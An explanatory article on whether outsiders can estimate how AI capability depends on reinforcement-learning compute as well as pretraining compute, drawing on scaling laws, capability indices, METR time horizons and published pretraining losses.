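# Reinforcement-learning compute as a second axis of AI capability: can outsiders fit the curve?

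## Two stages of training, two amounts of compute

Reinforcement-learning compute is the computation used in the later of two stages of training a large language model. In the earlier stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics and programming problems, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. For years pretraining took nearly all of the compute, so a single compute figure was enough for forecasting what a model could do or for regulating it. Large gains now come from RL, and developers seldom publish how much compute they use for it. It is an open question whether outsiders can still work out how capability depends on compute.

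### Pretraining and its loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of one. The model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

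Pretraining runs the network over a very large body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then shifts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual token. The average penalty over text that the model has not trained on is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, which means that the model is on average as unsure as someone guessing among seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), adds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a predictor of text is equivalently a compressor of it. The model at the end of this stage is called the base model.

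The compute that pretraining takes is easy to estimate. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another 4. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of text, the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The paper also reports operation-by-operation counts for six smaller models, and the rule came within about 10% of each. It does a little worse on Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, giving $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP against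 published counts of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ and $6.3 \times 10^{23}$. So an outsider who knows both $N$ and $D$ can still be a fifth too low, though this error is small compared with those RL introduces.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the result of a run from what went into it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with what people now call the Chinchilla form:

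$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from limited training on limited data. Fitting the constants gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these values, ten times more data cuts the data term roughly in half.

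With Chinchilla's numbers, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With Gopher's, it gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. The two models took nearly the same compute, and the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, the smaller one, because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. That is a fairly impressive prediction, since Chinchilla was more than four times the size of any model in the fit. Other researchers have since disputed the exact constants, as *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes, but the form has held up well enough for that paper to apply it to quantum chemistry.

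The formula has two inputs, $N$ and $D$, but under one condition it reduces to a single input. Suppose that the developer always divides the compute between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. Then $N$ and $D$ each grow as a fixed power of $C$, and both fractions shrink at the same rate:

$$L(C) = E + \frac{K}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \approx 0.15$$

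$K$ is another constant. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of the loss above $E$. This relation made training compute a convenient yardstick.

Developers do not always divide a fixed training budget between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. For Chinchilla's budget, that division is about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio hardly changes with budget because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some developers train small models on far more text than this because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Two models with the same $C$ can therefore differ in loss before RL begins.

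### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

RL post-training starts from the base model, or from a version of it that has already had some further training on worked examples. The clearest public account of how it works is that of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model named R1-Zero, which they trained from a base model by RL alone. One round goes like this:

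1. The procedure draws prompts from a stock of tasks with checkable answers. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions at each step.
2. The model writes several rollouts for each prompt, a rollout being one complete attempt. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later on.
3. A program checks every rollout. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and for code it runs the program against test cases.
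4. The check becomes a number, the reward. DeepSeek added a second reward, of equal weight, for keeping to the required layout.
5. The procedure updates the parameters so that rollouts with a high reward become more likely and those with a low reward less likely.

"High" here means high for that question. DeepSeek's method converts the reward $r_i$ of each rollout into an advantage $a_i$ by comparing it with the other rollouts in its group:

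$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are right. Ignoring layout, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives the update no direction, although the developer has paid for every token. How much a model improves from a given amount of RL compute therefore depends on how hard the tasks are for it. Two other terms in the method limit the size of each update and how far the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

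R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard fifteen-question competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward had no term for length. Part of the gain in accuracy came as a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the permitted length. Someone who sees only the finished model can mistake the effect of a change in recipe (the algorithm, data, tasks and settings, as distinct from the amount of compute) for the effect of more compute.

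Pretraining gets a correction at every token of existing text, whereas in RL the model must generate a whole rollout, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens, before the check returns a single reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which one group of processors only generates rollouts while another updates the parameters. RL compute is the total FLOP for generating, scoring and updating, so the pretraining estimate $6ND$ does not carry over unchanged.

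A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers had long used RL to make language models more helpful and better behaved, which took little compute. That changed with OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. It also includes two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. One shows accuracy rising with the compute used for RL, and the other shows it rising with answer-time compute, which the finished model uses to think about a question. DeepSeek-R1, a fuller version of R1-Zero, followed in January 2025. DeepSeek released the model and described the method, so other researchers could see how the training worked.

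According to Khatri and colleagues, RL compute then grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. They also found that understanding of how to scale RL had lagged behind this growth, and called developers' methods "more art than science". RL had no formulas comparable to those for pretraining, such as Chinchilla's.

### The problem for an outside analyst

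On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Some took considerably less, and the group included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had earlier backed the same figure, $10^{26}$ FLOP, as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold ten times lower. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried that capable models trained with so little compute would undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

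The declared figure includes RL, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN relays, but it is only an upper limit on the two stages' combined compute. A model that spent 5% of its compute on RL and one that spent half could both fall just under that limit, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same abilities. According to a reply in the same thread, "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more.

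A single total for training compute used to be good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, and writers from Google DeepMind note in a joint article that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. They argue that a FLOP of RL has lately added more capability than a FLOP of further pretraining, so a single total understates the capability of models with a heavy RL stage. They base this on models from 2024 and 2025, when RL was still a small share of training compute, and the advantage may not last as that share grows.

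To estimate how much each kind of compute adds to capability, an analyst can test the released models and use what developers have disclosed. The public data on pretraining has recently improved. In November 2026 OpenAI published a loss series that runs back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used its 13 models to show that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Anthropic then published its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on RL. An analyst can therefore learn something about the base model from a loss series, but not about what the developer did to it afterwards.

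There is much less data on RL. When Epoch AI looked into the compute behind early reasoning models, it had to work from a graph in an OpenAI broadcast with an unexplained compute axis, processor-hours reported by Nvidia, and an estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also said that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, but Epoch AI could not tell whether those sums referred to any real model.

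With one input, scattered evidence might do. The analyst would plot each model's score against the logarithm of its compute and draw a line. A line has two unknowns, its height and its slope, so three or four models are enough to fit it and to get some idea of whether it fits. With two inputs, even the simplest formula for a score $S$ has three unknowns, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$S = a + b \log C_{\text{pre}} + c \log C_{\text{RL}}$$

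$C_{\text{pre}}$ is pretraining compute and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is RL compute. We can estimate $b$ and $c$ separately only if the two kinds of compute vary independently across models. If a developer raises both in step with each generation, its models fall along a single path, and many pairs of $b$ and $c$ will fit them equally well. Pretraining has a mild version of this problem. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains that fitting loss to $N$ and $D$ separately requires good runs across a broad range of combinations, while fitting it to total compute requires only the best run at each budget. Researchers inside a laboratory can carry out the missing runs, but an outsider has only the models the company chose to release.

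The problem is worse when a developer does not report RL compute, because each new model then adds an unknown as well as a score. Six models give six scores but nine unknowns (the three constants and six amounts of RL compute). The constants are not identifiable from those data alone, so even careful fitting cannot narrow them to one set of values. Fitting the curve requires other information, such as estimates of RL compute that do not depend on the scores, or experiments in which researchers varied RL on a model they controlled.

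The analyst first chooses a capability score, holds answer-time compute fixed, and checks that capability rises when pretraining stays the same. The next step is to count RL compute, estimating it where the developer has reported none. Experiments on single base models suggest the shape of the curve, and comparisons between base models suggest how pretraining alters it. The analyst needs these results before fitting a two-input curve to a developer's released models and comparing a declared figure with it.

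## Choosing a capability score and fixing the compute used at answer time

The fit needs one number per model for its vertical axis, on a scale that works for both the weakest and the strongest model in the set. Ideally the scale is also even, so that one unit means about the same improvement anywhere on it. On an uneven scale, a bend in the fitted curve could come from the scale rather than from compute. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is even, because each one tracks something related to capability but not identical to it.

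Lewis is probably right, but the objection doesn't rule out every use of the curve. Stretching the scale unevenly while keeping the models in the same order changes the curve's shape, but any two mixes of pretraining and RL compute with equal predicted scores will still have equal predicted scores. An analyst can therefore hope to learn how much pretraining a given amount of RL replaces, even with an imperfect scale. It is harder to say whether returns to RL are diminishing, or whether RL adds more to a stronger base model, because those answers can change with the scale.

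### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. That share has to stay between 0 and 100%, so the score tends to follow an S-shape as capability rises. The usual formula for the S is the logistic function:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute raises $x$ by exactly 1, so returns to compute are constant. Starting from $x = -2$, the scores at successive tenfold steps are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. An analyst who has only the last four models sees gains of 15, 7 and 3 points, and would naturally conclude that compute is losing its effect. Someone who has only the first three sees gains of 15 and 23 points, and might conclude that the effect is growing.

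With two inputs, the S-shape can also make the effect of one seem to depend on the other when it doesn't. If RL adds exactly 1 to $x$ for every base model, a base model at 50% gains 23 points, while one at 88% gains only 7. RL then seems to do less for stronger base models, even though its effect on $x$ is the same for both.

The analyst can try to undo the S-shape by converting each score $s$ back to $x = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. This works well enough in the middle of the range. Near the top, going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can outweigh a real difference between models. A score of 100% has no finite $x$. Since most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years of their release, no single benchmark covers a long series of models.

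### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses their method, with different units, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A least-squares fit finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a mild penalty that discourages extreme values. The fit uses no release dates and no training compute. That suits the present purpose, since an index with compute already built into it would make a fit against compute circular.

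A small invented example shows how the method compares models that never took the same test. Let both benchmarks have a slope of 4. Model X took only the easy one and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Z took only the hard one and also scored 50%. Model Y took both and scored 88% and 12%. Turning the formula round gives

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

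which puts Y at $\frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 0.5$ above the easy benchmark and 0.5 below the hard one. The benchmarks are therefore 1 unit apart, and so are X and Z. For comparison, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65.

The real fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate 253 unknowns. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, capability rose by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a single training recipe, though the families ranged from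 0.28 to 0.46. This rate can roughly convert errors in the index into errors in compute.

Ho and colleagues report several checks on the uncertainty:

- Their error bar for a model shows how far its capability can move before the fit's error grows by 5%. This measures sensitivity and is not a confidence interval.
- They refitted the index 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. Growth at the frontier mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, around a main estimate of 0.55.
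- Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicize than on others. The difference was not statistically significant, but at the Llama rate it is worth a doubling of training compute.
- A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve did. The data therefore do not settle how much a gain near the top of a benchmark should count.

These errors are small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They matter more when comparing models with similar scores, such as the ten most capable in the 2025 data, which were within about 0.2 units of one another.

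A single score also hides how a model's strengths vary by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models fell short on one that involves images. If all the models in a fit come from one developer and share the same strengths and weaknesses, the constant $a$ absorbs most of the effect. However, RL may change those strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. An index built mostly from such tests will probably show a larger effect of RL than one that tests more writing or judgement, so any published estimate of $c$ should be accompanied by the mix of benchmarks used.

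### Anthropic's index and METR's task lengths

Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used it to study whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and said the cause was uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up in capabilities.

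An index that a company computes internally can include benchmarks that nobody else can run. Without the individual scores, an outsider cannot drop a benchmark to see how much the result changes, or check that every model had the same compute at answer time. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) face a similar difficulty, since the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. AECI may track capability well, but outsiders have to take that largely on trust. AECI and ECI values should not go into the same fit unless someone has shown that the two indices share a zero and a unit.

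METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is in units that are easier to grasp. METR times people on software tasks, and a model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of this horizon rises roughly linearly with their index ($R^2 = 0.85$), and that one unit on the index corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer.

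Equal steps in the logarithm of the horizon are not equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In a fit, models crossing the easier range would seem to gain unusually much from added compute. Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes $a$ but not $b$ or $c$.

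The larger problem in late 2026 is that the tasks are becoming too easy for the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people 8 hours or less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

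Time horizons are also not available for every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR may measure a model late or skip it, and an analyst with six models can hardly spare one. Converting index values into task lengths to fill in missing measurements looks risky. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that task lengths inferred from ECI, at 80% success, are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's. Some of that difference may reflect messier tasks, but it is still a good reason to leave an ECI-style index in its own units and use time horizons as a check.

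### Why answer-time compute has to stay fixed

A reasoning model's score rises when it can think for longer. Where a model had results at several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the best one, which is sensible for tracking the frontier but lets answer-time compute differ between models. They list Claude Opus 4 at 2.26 with up to 16,000 tokens of thinking, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 with up to 64,000. Because the older model had four times the allowance, the 0.04 difference is a poor measure of what the newer model's training added.

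The effect can be large. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads OpenAI's graph for o1 as showing that 100 times more answer-time compute took its accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. That is 30 points per decade. The formula for the score therefore needs another term, with $T$ for the number of tokens a model spends on an answer:

$$S = a + b\log C_{\text{pre}} + c\log C_{\text{RL}} + d\log T$$

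If the analyst leaves out $T$ and each decade of RL compute also lengthens the model's answers by $g$ decades, the analyst will estimate $c + dg$ instead of $c$. For example, if ten times more RL tripled the length of the answers, $g$ would be about 0.48. At o1's rate, about 14 points of the apparent effect of RL would then come from longer answers.

Unlike the other two inputs, $T$ is one that outsiders can often vary themselves, by running a released model at several settings. Ord used such data to split the gain from RL into two parts, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for its base model. Write $s_R(t)$ for the reasoning model's score with $t$ tokens, $s_B(t)$ for the earlier model's, $t_0$ for the earlier model's usual length and $t_1$ for the longest reasoning. The split is

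$$s_R(t_1) - s_B(t_0) = \underbrace{s_R(t_0) - s_B(t_0)}_{\text{direct RL boost}} + \underbrace{s_R(t_1) - s_R(t_0)}_{\text{longer reasoning}}$$

On three benchmarks, two of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), the parts were:

| Benchmark | Direct RL boost | Boost from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
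| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest reasoning was about 30 times the earlier model's usual length. Ord concludes that most of the gain came from using more tokens on each answer, which takes more compute every time the model is used. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the earlier model. If Anthropic had also improved the base model in between, the direct boost from RL would be even smaller. Percentage points are an uneven scale, as noted above, but Ord finds that the direct boost on the mock AIME is still well below the gain from longer reasoning with an S-curve instead of a straight line.

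The obvious reply is that RL is what made the long reasoning useful. Ord grants this, writing that RL "unlocked" the ability to use much longer chains of thought. The same total gain also splits in the opposite order:

$$s_R(t_1) - s_B(t_0) = \big[s_B(t_1) - s_B(t_0)\big] + \big[s_R(t_1) - s_B(t_1)\big]$$

In the reverse order, the earlier model gets the extra tokens before RL is added. If those tokens would not raise its score, the first bracket is zero and RL is credited with all 34 points on MATH level 5, compared with 6 in Ord's order. The data include no score for the earlier model at 30 times its usual length, so we can't tell where between 6 and 34 RL's share lies in this order. The dispute is largely about definitions. Ord's split suits a question about the cost of running the model, while the reverse split is closer to what RL training achieved. The fit therefore has no single value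 of $c$ until the analyst chooses a token limit.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes experiments that support the same conclusion. AISI ran recent models at a series of token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software-engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only in runs of 10 million tokens or more. But on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual limit. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work.

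AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time they take a person. A low token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first and flattens the scores of the strongest models, which looks like diminishing returns, as a saturated benchmark does. For cybersecurity, AISI estimated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. At the current frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models from the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

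Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so $d$ differs between models, and using the same correction for $T$ on all of them would remove only part of the error. Running every model at the same token limit is safer, but it only approximates equal compute, because a token from a larger model takes more compute and outsiders seldom know the size of a closed model.

### Which scores to compare

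Two models belong in the same fit only if one evaluator ran both on the same benchmarks, with the same tools and the same token limit. The analyst should leave out benchmarks on which nearly every model scores below about 5% or above about 95%, and build an ECI-style index from the rest. If the only scores available are each model's best, from runs with different limits, they can show the models' rough order but should not be used to estimate $c$.

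The curve is worth fitting separately at a low and a high limit on answer-time compute. A low limit, or a run with written reasoning switched off, comes closest to measuring the direct effect of RL. Such a test can still be informative for strong models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the OpenAI model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the model nearly saturated the tasks. The high limit should be one at which scores have stopped rising. It measures the combined effect of RL and the long reasoning that RL makes useful. If the newest models are still improving at that limit while older ones have levelled off, the newest scores are lower bounds, and the gap between generations is larger than the fit will show.

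## Testing whether capability rises when pretraining stays the same

The cleanest test of a second axis would be to give copies of one base model different amounts of RL and compare their scores. Outsiders cannot do this with closed models, but they have had a fair substitute since December 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each published the pretraining losses of a long series of models, including several with nearly the same loss and very different scores.

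### Equal losses, unequal scores

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026 to propose loss as a shared measure for developers. The losses cover 13 base models, tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with the losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1 and compared both series with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese outlet's account of that reply.

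| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Claude 3.6 is an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released without reasoning training, scores 12 points lower than o3 even though its base model predicts code better than o3's does. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss.

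AECI is a private index, but at least part of this result also appears on a public one, Epoch AI's ECI. There, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The 4.4-point gap is smaller than Anthropic's 6.5 points, but the order is the same. Comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's on AECI is less reliable, because Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public versions.

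*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with loss $L$ will usually score at least $f(L)$, where $f$ rises as the loss falls, and RL can raise the score further. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 presumably score near their lower bounds, because neither had much reasoning training. If so, better pretraining raised the bound by about 10 points between them. The reasoning models o1 and o3 score well above their lower bounds.

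The qualifier "tends to" is needed because a developer can always do a poor job of training a good base model. Pachocki puts more emphasis on pretraining, writing that later methods mostly "harness" the intelligence that comes from it. That is compatible with the table if harnessing can be worth 22 points. The two views would differ if each loss had a ceiling, a score that no amount of RL could exceed. If there is a ceiling for a loss of about 0.9, it isn't clear that OpenAI had reached it with o3. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On this account, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from what it did after pretraining.

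### What equal loss does not hold fixed

The table compares models at equal loss, but the curve an analyst wants to fit has compute on its axis, and models with equal loss can differ in training compute. In the Chinchilla formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on about 14 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as Chinchilla, which is seven times its size, but takes about one and a half times the compute. Better data or a better architecture reduces the compute needed, so a later model may match an old loss with much less. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would also help anyone trying to fit this curve.

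Equal loss also doesn't show that two models share a base model. GPT-4o and o1 probably do, since their losses agree to three decimal places, but o3 is less clear. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI built the released o3 on GPT-4.1, a cheaper model pretrained later, and a loss of 0.902 would fit that guess reasonably well. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is therefore safer, and still leaves a gap of 15.5 points.

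Better pretraining probably doesn't explain those points. GPT-4.5 was a much more visible improvement in pretraining, and it gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. It would be odd if an improvement too small to show up in the loss had gained more. The loss figures don't rule pretraining out, though, because they cover only code from one company's codebase, and a base model might have become better at mathematics or science without predicting that code any better.

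So something after pretraining raised the scores, but it is harder to attribute the rise to RL compute because developers changed several things at once. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, more answer-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months of 2024. The training tasks changed too. Progress did not accelerate on one index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training had not focused on that kind of setting. If so, the effect of RL compute depends heavily on which tasks the developer uses it for.

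Longer answers probably account for part of the 7.6-point gain from Claude 3.6 to Claude 3.7, the first of the Claude models compared here to have an extended thinking mode. The gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 was 2.9 points. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with the mode off, and turning it on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also complicates the comparison. In one documented case, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on outputs from an early version of its reasoning model, R1, and then used V3 as the base for the released R1. V3 therefore already had some of the gains from RL, although the compute behind them went into a different model, so comparing V3 with R1 would understate RL's contribution. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether anything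 similar happened with the models in the table.

Losses also cannot be compared between the two companies, because each measures on its own data and in its own units. Claude's 0.279 therefore does not mean that Claude predicts text three times better than GPT-4o. Faisal reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the two curves. Even the way a model splits text into tokens changes the loss. Suppose a new tokenizer, the program that splits the text, produces 5% fewer tokens from the same text. A model that predicts the text as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises by about 5%. A true loss of 0.86 in the old units would become 0.90 in the new ones.

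This may have happened in OpenAI's series. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. If they don't, OpenAI's pretraining improved more between 2023 and 2024 than the chart shows. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 would still be valid if those two models use the same tokenizer.

### How much pretraining the step to reasoning was worth

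A 15-point gain is hard to interpret without knowing how much extra pretraining compute would have produced it. About a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI used benchmark scores instead of losses to ask how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch AI calls the answer the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG.

The method starts with one developer's ordinary models, such as the GPT series, and fits an S-curve to their scores on a benchmark as pretraining compute rises:

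$$s = \sigma(u + v \log_{10} C_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are constants from the fit. The next step is to take the reasoning model's score $s_R$ and find the compute $C^*$ at which the curve reaches it. Dividing by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart gives the gain:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C^*}{C_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the ordinary model is on the curve at 50% and the reasoning model scores 75%, a rise of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ in log-odds. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute also raises the log-odds by $v = 1.1$, the CEG is 10. If the fitted slope were half that, the CEG would be 100. A moderate error in the slope therefore causes a very large error in the CEG, and the slope is estimated from only a few models.

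Epoch AI estimated a CEG of about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Its estimates for several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, on that benchmark and two mathematics ones, mostly ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. If both figures are about right, a small addition to training compute improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, at least on these benchmarks.

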